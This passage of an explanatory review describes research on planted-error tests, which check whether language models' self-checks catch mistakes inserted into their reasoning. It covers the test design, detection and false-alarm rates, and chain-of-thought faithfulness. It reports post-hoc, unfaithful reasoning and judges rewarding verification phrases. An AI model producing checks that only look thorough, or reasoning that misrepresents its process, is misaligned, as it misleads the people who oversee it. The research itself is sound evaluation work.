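# Planted-error tests of whether AI models' self-checks catch mistakes

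## What is a planted-error test, and how does it work?

A planted-error test checks whether an AI model catches mistakes when it reviews its own work. The experimenter puts a mistake into a piece of reasoning, knowing where it is and what the correct version would be, and gives the text to a language model. The model may point out the mistake and correct it, or it may build on the mistake and reach a wrong answer.

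The reasoning is usually a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. At first, users had to elicit this text with prompts like "Let's think step by step", but developers now train models to write it unprompted. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely) or from the output of a model trained that way. These chains often contain self-checks, which are passages where the model writes that it is verifying, re-examining or doubting its own work.

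### Why reading a self-check is not enough

Suppose a model works out that the answer to a problem is 18 and then writes "Let me verify: yes, 18." It may have redone the calculation and would have rejected any other number, or it may have written "yes" only because that word so regularly follows "let me verify" in its training text, in which case it would have approved 20 just as readily. When the answer is right, both processes produce the same words, so a reader can't tell which one occurred. More examples don't help much, because most self-checks in ordinary output change nothing, as *First Try Matters* (2025) found by comparing models' first answers with their final ones. The labelling instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) put "Let me recompute... I still get 70" in the same category whether 70 is right or wrong.

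Training may also reward the wording of a self-check. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual reward in mathematics depends only on the final answer. A correct solution therefore gets the same credit whether its self-check is thorough or superficial. Some developers add a second model to grade the reasoning, but *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait, let me think" noticeably sway model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for the same bias by inserting a similar phrase between a better answer and a worse one, so that the worse one appears to result from reflection.

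How much this matters in practice is less clear. Tan and colleagues compared their model judge with human raters on 332 solutions that had the right answer. The judge gave solutions with a verification phrase an average score of 0.88 and the others 0.84. The human raters gave them 0.86 and 0.83, so the judge may have scored the solutions with the phrase higher because they were slightly better. In one of their examples, two models solve the same logarithm equation correctly, but only the one trained with the judge then substitutes x = 9 back into the equation. That model really does the arithmetic, but it is unknown whether it would have reported a mismatch if there had been one.

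When experimenters plant an error, they know what the model's check should catch. If the right answer is 18, the text gives 20 and the model writes "let me verify: yes, 20", the check has failed, regardless of what happened inside the model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives two reasons for planting errors instead of waiting for models to make their own. Models are accurate enough that natural errors are scarce, and each model makes different ones, so two models would never face the same test.

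### The procedure on one problem

Take this problem: Mia has 6 pens and buys 3 boxes of 4 pens each. How many pens does she have? A model writes:

1. The boxes hold 3 × 4 = 12 pens.
2. With the 6 she had, that makes 12 + 6 = 18.
3. The answer is 18.

The experimenter first confirms that the solution is correct. If the model could not solve the original problem, a wrong final answer might not be due to the planted error. Von Recum and colleagues used 600 competition math problems that all nine of their models had solved, along with smaller sets in science and logic. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, kept only solutions with the right answer and at least three steps.

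The experimenter then changes the first step to "3 × 4 = 14". The change has to matter for the result, and it is easy to choose one that doesn't. If a model can carry the false number forward and still reach the right answer, a right answer doesn't show that it recovered from the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked by hand that each number they altered was essential to the solution.

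The experimenter then deletes steps 2 and 3, which follow the altered step. Otherwise, the model could copy 18 from the last line.

The experimenter puts the remaining text into the model's own turn as a prefill, which is text that the model continues as if it had written it. The experimenter leaves out the marker that would end the turn, so the model's next words follow directly after "14 pens". Tsui tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reasoning that only these give the experimenter such control over the model's turn. That is one reason most of the evidence on planted errors comes from open-weight models.

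Finally, the experimenter scores the continuation. The model may write "14 + 6 = 20" (error propagation), "wait, 3 × 4 is 12" and then 18 (stated correction), or "12 + 6 = 18" without mentioning the error (silent recovery). A model can check its work and still answer 20. For example, "Let me verify: 20 − 6 = 14, yes" is correct arithmetic, but it checks only the addition, not the false multiplication.

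Models generate text partly at random, so a single continuation is weak evidence. Von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations of each altered chain and, in their main measure, counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Scoring the text of a continuation takes more judgement than scoring its final answer. Jia and Mu first used a keyword rule that treated "wait" and "actually" as signs of correction, but found that it went wrong when the planted text itself contained correction words. They replaced it with a language model as judge and had two people label 500 continuations to check the judge's reliability.

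### Choices in the design

Experimenters plant many kinds of mistakes. In arithmetic, they change a number or swap an operator, so that 12 + 6 becomes 12 − 6. For questions of knowledge and logic, Jia and Mu negate a factual claim, reverse a conclusion, insert a misleading analogy, rule out the correct option or confidently assert a wrong one. They concede that models do not spontaneously write such sentences, but argue that models increasingly continue from text they did not write, such as tool output, retrieved documents or another AI agent's reasoning, which can contain errors.

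The choice of error affects the score. In a 2024 experiment, Yee and colleagues raised a number by either 1 or 101, and all three models they tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B) recovered more often from the larger error. In another experiment, they tested only GPT-4 and varied where the correct value could be found. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number had appeared earlier, such as in the question, and could be copied. It recovered least often when the same wrong result appeared twice, which made the mistake look confirmed. A high detection rate on crude errors is therefore weak evidence that a model will catch subtle ones.

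Tsui dealt with this by building three sets of increasing difficulty. The easiest contains errors such as "1 + 1 = 3". The middle set has word problems with errors that a model wrote on request: a misreading of the question, a bad plan or a slip in execution. The hardest uses natural errors from wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 produced, although the model under test did not make them.

The error's position also matters, because after an early error the model has more reasoning left in which it can build on the mistake or notice it. Jia and Mu alter steps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain. Von Recum and colleagues use five points, from 10% to 90% of its length.

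The experimenter also decides whose text to alter. Tsui puts the same wrong sentence either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. If a model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 but doesn't correct the same sentence in its own turn, a lack of arithmetic knowledge can't explain the missed error.

Experimenters must also decide what to ask the model. To test whether it checks its work unprompted, they let it continue and add nothing. Yee and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to take care to notice and fix any mistakes. Another option is to end the altered solution and, in a new turn, ask the model to review it or identify the first wrong step. Jia and Mu avoid a new turn because the model could then solve the problem again from the question, and a correct answer would be weak evidence of how it handled the altered step. Asking for the wrong step also signals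 to the model that an error is likely, so the test measures what the model can find when it looks, which may be far more than it finds during ordinary writing.

### Controls

A model that writes "wait" after a planted error may be reacting to the error or to the seam, the point where somebody else's words interrupt its own. Distinguishing the two requires comparison cases without a mistake.

The simplest comparison is an untouched solution, cut at the same point and continued. Any wrong answers there come from chance, not the experimenter. Harmless edits change the wording but keep the content, while irrelevant noise disrupts the text without adding a false claim that the model could believe. Von Recum and colleagues tested both alongside their errors. Their harmless edits were a paraphrase of the chain so far and one added step by a different model. Their noise was random characters or a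 paragraph from Wikipedia. They compared these with a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

The controls were necessary because models also expressed doubt when no error had been planted. In untouched chains, a classifier marked about 15% of sentences as expressing doubt about the preceding reasoning. Doubt jumped after the planted errors, but it also jumped after the noise and rose somewhat after the harmless added step. One model responded to a correct step from elsewhere with "Wait, actually, that's correct". Counting every "wait" as a detection would have credited the model with finding an error that did not exist.

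Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The share of doubtful sentences in the continuation fell to about 8%, and the accuracy of the models' final answers fell more consistently than under any other edit, although the paraphrase contained no mistake. The paraphrase had apparently removed the hesitant phrases, and the models continued in the more assertive style. It covered everything up to the cut, so rewording a single step presumably has a smaller effect. Still, an error written in another model's wording could lower accuracy partly because of the wording, and without a paraphrase control, researchers would attribute the whole drop to the error.

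### Rates, and what an alarm is worth

Experimenters report results as rates, and each rate has its own denominator.

| Rate | What it divides |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | planted errors that the model flags, by all planted errors |
| Localisation | planted errors whose step the model names correctly, by all planted errors |
| Repair | detected errors that the model puts right, by all detected errors |
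| False alarm | correct steps or solutions that the model flags, by all correct ones |

Experimenters define these rates differently, especially the repair rate, which some calculate as a share of all planted errors rather than of detected ones. The difference can be large. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The errors were the agents' own rather than planted, but the rates are calculated the same way. On average, the agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected, so they repaired roughly 30% of all their wrong solutions.

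A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, since a model that objects to everything detects every error. How far to believe an alarm also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a check flags 80 of 100 solutions with a planted error and 30 of 100 clean ones. In that test, 80 of the 110 alarms are true, or 73%. If 5% of 1,000 real solutions are wrong, the same check, at the same rates, would flag 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 285 of the 950 right ones. Only 40 of those 325 alarms would be true, or about 12%.

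In general, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of solutions that are wrong to begin with, the share of alarms that are true is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In this example, the formula shows that reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are true by more than catching every error would. If the check caught every error but kept its false-alarm rate of 30%, only 15% of its alarms would be true. If it still missed one error in five but had a false-alarm rate of 5%, 46% would be true. When errors are rare, most flagged solutions are correct ones, simply because there are so many more of them. A test that plants an error in every solution cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because it includes no correct solutions. Solutions that pass the check are less likely to be wrong than solutions overall. Of the 675 that pass in the example, 10 are wrong,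 which is 1.5% instead of the original 5%.

The agents in the study by Luo and colleagues were in nearly the reverse situation. Their false-alarm rate was about 10%, and 93% of their alarms were true. The second figure is high largely because the tasks were hard. About 68% of the agents' first complete solutions were wrong, so even an alarm raised at random would usually have been true. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only a quarter of the alarms would be true if 5% of solutions were wrong. The high error rate also made passed checks less reliable, and when a check found nothing wrong, the solution was right only about half the time.

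### The origin of the test

The method comes from research on a different question: whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that leads to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One worry was post-hoc reasoning, where the model has in effect settled on an answer before it writes any justification. Their results describe a model from 2023 and are now out of date. Evidence for how current models behave comes from 2025 and 2026.

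The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had tuned to be a helpful assistant, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question. These averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. They used a second model, without the assistant tuning, to make the mistakes. They showed it a few examples, then a question and one sentence of reasoning, and asked it to rewrite the sentence with at least one mistake added. They estimated that the mistake was plausible at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the original sentence with the false one, discarded everything after it, let the first model continue the reasoning, and asked for its final answer.

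In one of their examples, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The problem asks what share of the whole people own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two percentages and gets 7.2%, which is correct. The altered chain replaces 24% with 20%. The model continued from the altered figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, then gave 4.67% as its final answer.

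Lanham and colleagues measured how often the final answer stayed the same. For each set of questions, they plotted this share against the position of the mistake and used the area above the curve as the score, which is roughly the proportion of answers that changed. The score was 0.52 for algebra word problems and 0.31 for a test of logical reasoning, but only 0.07 for easy school science. They suggest that the model relied on its chain of thought for questions it could not answer well without it. With no chain of thought, it answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

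Companion tests supported this result. Cutting the chain short without adding a mistake ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain why chains of thought help. Paraphrasing the chain barely reduced accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording. Paraphrasing did more harm to the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested three years later. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, so the more capable model was less faithful by this measure.

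In tests of faithfulness, a changed answer was the good result. If a false step changes the answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning, so a reader can learn something from it about where the answer came from. Lanham and colleagues called this evidence, not proof, because they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning. In a test of self-checks, the same outcome is a failure because the model has not corrected the error. In the question about televisions, the model continued with the incorrect figure of 20%, even though it had access to the question, which gave 24%.

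The two readings are compatible, since a model can depend on its written reasoning and be bad at checking it. But they differ on the answers that did not change. Lanham and colleagues compared only final answers, so a model that wrote "wait, the question says 24%" and went back to 7.2% would have scored the same as one that ignored the mistake. Both would have counted towards post-hoc reasoning. Yee and colleagues saw this problem a year later. They noted that researchers had generally taken a right answer after a planted error as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but a model that announces the error and explains its correction gives no such sign. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) makes the same distinction and counts a corrected error as unfaithful only if the model fixes it without acknowledging it. To make this distinction, an experimenter has to score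 what the model writes after the planted error as well as its final answer.

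## Can models find a planted error when asked to look for one?

The easiest test is to give a model a finished solution and tell it to find the mistake, so that the model doesn't have to decide that something needs checking. A typical request, printed in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), gives the problem and the numbered steps and asks for the number of the incorrect step, or −1 if all steps are correct. It also tells the model not to solve the problem. A model that works out its own answer and compares it with the given one can reject a wrong solution without judging the steps.

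### BIG-Bench Mistake

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, ordering items from clues, doing arithmetic with several operations, and closing a string of brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). The errors were PaLM 2's own rather than planted, but the experimenters still knew where the first error was, because people had marked it in each solution, or a program had for most of the bracket puzzles.

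The models of 2023 did badly. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step containing the mistake or correctly reported that there was no mistake. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, scored 40% overall when it had to name the step straight away and 53% when the researchers asked about each step separately.

Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately. They had PaLM 2 redo the first wrong step in each solution until it produced something different, with up to eight tries, and then continue from there. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding errors was the bottleneck, not fixing them. That is fair as a comparison of the two, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. PaLM 2 also didn't have to understand its mistake,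 because the researchers gave it another try at the step without telling it that the step was wrong.

Von Recum and colleagues later ran the same benchmark on reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and QwQ-32B. The scores are percentages.

| Task | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
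| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The GPT-4 column puts the model at a slight disadvantage, since its scores come from the condition where it had to answer without reasoning first. When Tyen and colleagues let it write out its reasoning about each step, it scored 91% on shuffled objects, about the same as o3, but the same procedure cut its score on logical deduction to 10%. The effect of reasoning training also seems to vary widely by task. Von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The two scored almost the same on arithmetic and shuffled objects, but on word sorting the reasoning version scored 51% and the other 3%.

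These scores are a poor measure of false alarms, because each one combines flawed and clean solutions, and about 78% of the solutions in the benchmark contain an error. Only six of the 300 logical deduction solutions were free of mistakes. Accuracy on the clean solutions fell considerably as Tyen and colleagues moved from asking one question about the whole solution to asking for written reasoning about every step. They suggest that each additional judgement gives the model another chance to report an error that isn't there.

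### Valid solutions that look unfamiliar

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, measured false alarms directly, using linear equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. The researchers wrote some solutions that began with a usual step, such as subtracting 2*x* from both sides, and others that began with a valid but unusual one, such as doubling both sides. They planted an arithmetic or algebraic error in two thirds of the solutions, and in half of the flawed ones they changed the last line to the correct answer. They asked three open-weight models whether every step was valid and, if not, which step went wrong first.

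On the usual route, the models accepted at least 92% of the valid solutions and rejected at least 82% of the flawed ones. The next table shows the results for the unusual routes, with the two types of flawed solution averaged.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions where it named the right step | Valid solutions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72% | 24% | 76% |
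| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 13% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 88% | 22% | 85% |

Anyone who saw only the first column would take these for decent checkers. But GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-14B rejected valid solutions more often than flawed ones, so their objections were no evidence of an error at all. The middle column suggests why. The models apparently objected to the unfamiliar move itself, and when a solution also happened to contain a planted error, the objection counted as a detection. (Malformed replies counted as wrong, so a few of the rejections of valid solutions may not have been real rejections.)

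Taking a majority vote over seven replies lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy in judging the steps of unusual solutions from 54% to 31%. Voting removes random slips, so the model's errors seem to be consistent. Fine-tuning had mixed results. After one form of it, combined with voting, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted every solution, valid or flawed, so it raised no false alarms but caught no errors. Another form, which added explanations written by a larger model, brought Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on unusual solutions to 97%. However, the training data covered the same six kinds of unusual move as the test, so the model may have learnt those moves rather than how to judge a step in general.

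These results come from small models and simple equations, and stronger models may well be less easily misled. Some researchers guard against the problem in the request. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), the instructions to Claude Opus 5.5 state that a valid method is not an error just because it differs from the reference solution.

### Where the error began

The same instructions state that a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result is not an error either. This matters because the first step that looks wrong may not be the one that went wrong. For instance, a misread condition can seem harmless until a later line produces a negative number of pens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a checker that compares each step only with earlier ones will miss some errors until their consequences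 appear. Their method also tests whether each step supports the next, and located first errors better than existing methods.

Marking a step that comes after the first mistake can do almost nothing to help a model correct its solution. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses a model that makes repeated attempts at a problem, marks one step of each failed attempt as wrong, and becomes less likely to take that step again. Suppose a solution has *n* steps and the model marks only steps in the second half until it has ruled them all out. If every early wrong turn leaves at least two ways to continue, the model's chance of getting the first step right does not improve for at least 2^(*n*/2) attempts, which is 1,024 for a 20-step solution. If the model marks the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the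 length of the solution. In a small test of whether a model can find that step, Wolf and colleagues planted single errors in arithmetic chains and equations and gave them to Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The model named the exact step in a fair share of cases and a later one in some others.

### Missing steps

Most of the errors described so far are false statements. Models are much worse at noticing when an argument leaves out something it needs. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) altered explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations in three ways: they removed a sentence on which the verdict depended, made a sentence contradict an earlier one, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Six models that can read images then judged whether the reasoning contained an error. They caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the fabrications,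 but only 30% to 68% of the omissions.

The researchers also repeated the question five times on a subset. Every contradiction was correctly identified in all five calls, but 58% of the omissions were missed in all five. People also had more trouble with omissions. Among 800 participants, who each read one explanation, 39% of those shown an omission reported an error, compared with 69% of those shown a contradiction.

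The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked a general question about factual or logical errors, the model found 31% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of the clean explanations. When the request defined the three kinds of error, the model found 79% of the omissions with no additional false alarms. Telling it specifically to look for a missing premise raised detection of omissions to 90%, but the model also objected to half of the clean explanations and caught fewer contradictions than it had with the definitions. So the lower figures partly reflect a vague question, not a lack of ability. But to ask a better question, the person asking has to know what sort of error to expect.

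One could also reasonably object to calling these failures, because explanations ordinarily leave out what the reader can supply. Park and colleagues concede that some participants may have found the missing sentence too obvious to mention. Unlike a planted multiplication error, which is wrong for any reader, a gap may or may not be an error, depending on how much the reader can be expected to fill in.

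### Right answers with bad reasoning

Missing steps were also the hardest flaw to notice in a study of mathematics by Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They made 1,001 problem-and-solution pairs with flawed reasoning but the original, correct final answer. To create the flaws, they shuffled the steps, deleted a step, removed a necessary fact from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

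Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but Claude Fable 5, the best grader, still gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions. The figure was 21.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.4% for GPT 5 and 74.8% for the older o1. The researchers call this difference between solving and grading a production-evaluation gap. Every model gave full marks to at least 90% of the sound solutions, so strictness doesn't explain the better scores. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, the models detected the error at least 97% of the time.

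Some of the missed errors reflect leniency more than a failure to notice. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution gives 40 miles remaining after the first stop, then puts the stops 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but assumed that the student had done it mentally, and gave full marks. This was a mistake because the grading instructions listed logical leaps as errors, but many teachers would have done the same. The 195 people in a parallel study had a smaller gap between solving and grading, solving 81% of problems and grading 75% of the flawed solutions correctly. However, they saw only grade-school problems, where the models also did better.

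Sun and colleagues suspected that the correct answer itself was swaying the models. The comparison with wrong-answer solutions can't settle this, because those contained different flaws. They therefore used activation patching, which changes part of a model's internal state while leaving the text alone. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers for every word or word fragment it reads. The test had three steps:

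1. Take a flawed solution with the right answer, say 20, that the model has judged valid.
2. Change the answer to 21, leave the reasoning as it was, and record the model's activations at the answer.
3. Give the model the original text again, overwrite its activations at the answer with the recorded ones, and let it write its verdict.

If the verdict changes to "invalid", the answer contributed to the original verdict, because the reasoning is identical. In four open-weight models, patching every layer reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts. This is close to the effect of typing the wrong answer into the text, as expected, because the model can access the answer only through those activations. Patching a single layer is more informative, and it still reversed 14% to 47% of the verdicts.

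This is good evidence that the verdict depends on the final answer, but weaker evidence that the correct answer had kept the model from noticing the flaw. A solution ending in 21 is wrong, so a model could reject it for its answer without noticing the bad reasoning. A correct answer also doesn't prevent models from catching every error. On the usual-route equations of Mazdarani and Toxtli, the models rejected flawed solutions just as often when the last line had been reset to the correct answer. Those errors were explicit false calculations, whereas most of the flaws that Sun and colleagues planted left each individual line true.

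Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a similar dependence in naturally occurring errors. Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for mistakes in 237 solutions that three leading models had written to very hard physics questions. One of the eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The checkers were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of error-free solutions that pass, on which guessing scores 50%. They averaged 64%, and 80% when they were also given the correct answer. With the answer, detection improved on solutions with wrong answers but showed no sign of improving on the 24 that reached the right answer through a faulty argument.

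The researchers then gave false reference answers to seven of the checkers. When they presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one, detection fell by 66 percentage points, to well below its level when they gave no answer. When they presented a wrong answer as correct alongside an error-free solution, objections rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new objections, the checker placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning, faulting a sound argument because its conclusion didn't match the answer supplied. A planted error that leads to a wrong answer is therefore a poor test of whether a model can check steps, unless the model also has to identify the faulty step.

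### What the request contributes

Asking a model to find the wrong step hints that there is one, so even a model that does all of this well may never look for errors unprompted. Park and colleagues' results show how much a more specific hint can help. The request also presents the solution as somebody else's work and usually as complete, so later steps can expose an earlier mistake. A model in the middle of its own reasoning has only the steps it has already written and no instruction to doubt them. Von Recum and colleagues tested models in that position in their main experiments.

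## Do models recover from an error planted in their own unfinished reasoning?

Von Recum and colleagues planted one wrong step in a reasoning model's own chain of thought. When the model continued from there, it nearly always reached the right answer. Other researchers gave models longer stretches of bad reasoning, or changed the conclusion of good reasoning, and found that models often followed the mistake.

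### One wrong step

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Five of them, the R1-Distill models, had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. A separate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the planted errors. For the wrong steps, the researchers instructed it to write something that sounded plausible and matched the style of the reasoning but led in a wrong direction.

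In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes a number 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the relation given in the problem.

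Each model produced 168,000 continuations in mathematics alone, covering seven kinds of edit at five positions, with eight continuations of each altered chain. The next table gives average robustness on those problems, where 100 means the model always recovered. The percentages in the headings show where the edit falls in the chain.

| Model | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, 90% | Correct step from another model, 10% | Paraphrase, 10% | Unrelated opening, 10% |
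| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.6 | 93.3 | 85.1 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 96.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 86.3 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.7 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 77.9 | 90.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 81.3 | 91.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 93.8 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 94.1 |
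| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 48.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 96.6 |

The smallest model recovered least often from a wrong step. Above 7 billion parameters, size made little difference to recovery. Nemotron, with 8 billion parameters, recovered more often than Phi, with 14 billion. Most models recovered less often when the error came early.

Much of the loss had little to do with the error. When the added step was correct but came from another model, scores at the 10% position were at most 3.5 points higher than after a wrong one, and Phi's was lower. Similarly, on the science problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 75.5 after an early wrong step and 79.8 after a correct one. It had solved each of these problems once, but that doesn't mean it solves them every time.

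Repeated errors lowered accuracy more than single errors did, mainly in weak models. On the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps and let the model write one paragraph after each. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still answered about 99% of the problems correctly after five errors. R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 95% after one error to 88% after five, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 63% to 46%.

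These scores may overstate how well the models recover, for two reasons. First, some of the planted errors were probably not errors. For the problem with the 5 in front, the paper's example of a wrong step is that the new number is 500 plus the original, which is 12 less than nine times the original. That correctly restates the problem. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct often failed to introduce an error, the nine models had fewer errors to recover from. Second, the scores count only final answers, so they include silent recoveries.

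Recovery made the reasoning longer, though a wrong step added relatively little compared with other disruptions. In eight of the models, a wrong step made the chain 9% to 32% longer than the same model's original. An irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia made it 53% to 665% longer, with the largest increase in the smallest model. The exception was Phi, whose chains grew to about five times their original length or more after nearly every kind of edit, even the addition of a correct step. Its figures therefore probably reflect the interruption more than the error.

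### Does doubt cause the recovery?

Models often expressed doubt straight after an edit, writing something like "Wait, no". The extra doubt faded within about five sentences, and doubt was slightly more common in continuations that ended in the right answer. Because paraphrasing lowered both doubt and accuracy, von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important recovery mechanism and that paraphrasing does harm by suppressing it.

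The link between doubt and right answers is only a correlation. A model that can tell a step is wrong will tend both to write "wait" and to solve the problem, even if writing "wait" contributes nothing. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has the same limitation. In reasoning that contained at least one detected failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher when the model corrected itself, but the researchers did not add or remove any self-corrections.

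Paraphrasing is better evidence because the researchers imposed it. But it changes more than the amount of doubt, and the nine models reacted differently. Three of the R1-Distill models wrote chains about 60% shorter and lost accuracy, which fits the idea that less doubt makes a model stop too soon. QwQ-32B's chains also became 44% shorter, but it still scored 99. Nemotron's became more than three times as long, and it scored 80 after an early paraphrase, compared with 99 after a correct added step. Shorter reasoning therefore can't be the general explanation for the lost accuracy. It is unclear whether QwQ-32B kept expressing doubt, because the breakdown of doubt by model covers only five of the smaller models.

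Some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1, the researchers' judge, rated 93 of 100 paraphrased mathematics chains equivalent to the originals. The changed paraphrases could explain part of the loss, but not R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's drop from 99 to 81, unless they were concentrated in that model's chains.

The classifier used to measure doubt also raises false alarms. In a validation set, it flagged 12% of the sentences that contained no doubt, so most of the 15% baseline in untouched chains could be false alarms. The rate after a paraphrase was only 8%, lower than the false-alarm rate in the validation set, so the classifier must raise fewer false alarms on plainly written text. Part of the measured fall in doubt may come from this difference. The sudden jump in doubt after an error is harder to explain this way.

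The researchers also added doubt directly by putting the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. They then measured the change in majority robustness, their five-out-of-eight measure. After an unrelated opening at the 10% position, the word raised it by 20.5 points on average. After a wrong step or a false fact, it added about one point at most, wherever the edit was. There was little room for improvement, though about 6% of the answers after one wrong step were still incorrect. The gain also varied across models. At the 10% position, it was 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B, which was especially prone to following unrelated openings, and 0.3 for QwQ-32B.

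"Wait" seems to help a model notice that it has strayed from the problem, but these results show little sign that it helps with a wrong calculation. The test had no neutral word for comparison, so even the larger effect might not depend on the word's meaning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compared "Wait," with the neutral word "Next," but only after correct steps. In a version of the open model OLMo-3 trained by reinforcement learning, the model changed a value no more often after "Wait," than after "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0). Judges still labelled more of the continuations after "Wait," as revisions, so the word made the text look more like a correction without leading the model to change more values.

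Other evidence suggests that doubt words serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability that a model assigned to an answer as it reasoned, and found that some occurrences of "wait" came before a jump in that probability and others after it. Those after the jump usually accompanied rechecking of a solution the model had already reached. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) prevented models from writing "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and similar words, and reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. Models can evidently solve ordinary problems without these words, but the experiment planted no errors, and a model can express doubt in other words.

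### Starting from a bad chain

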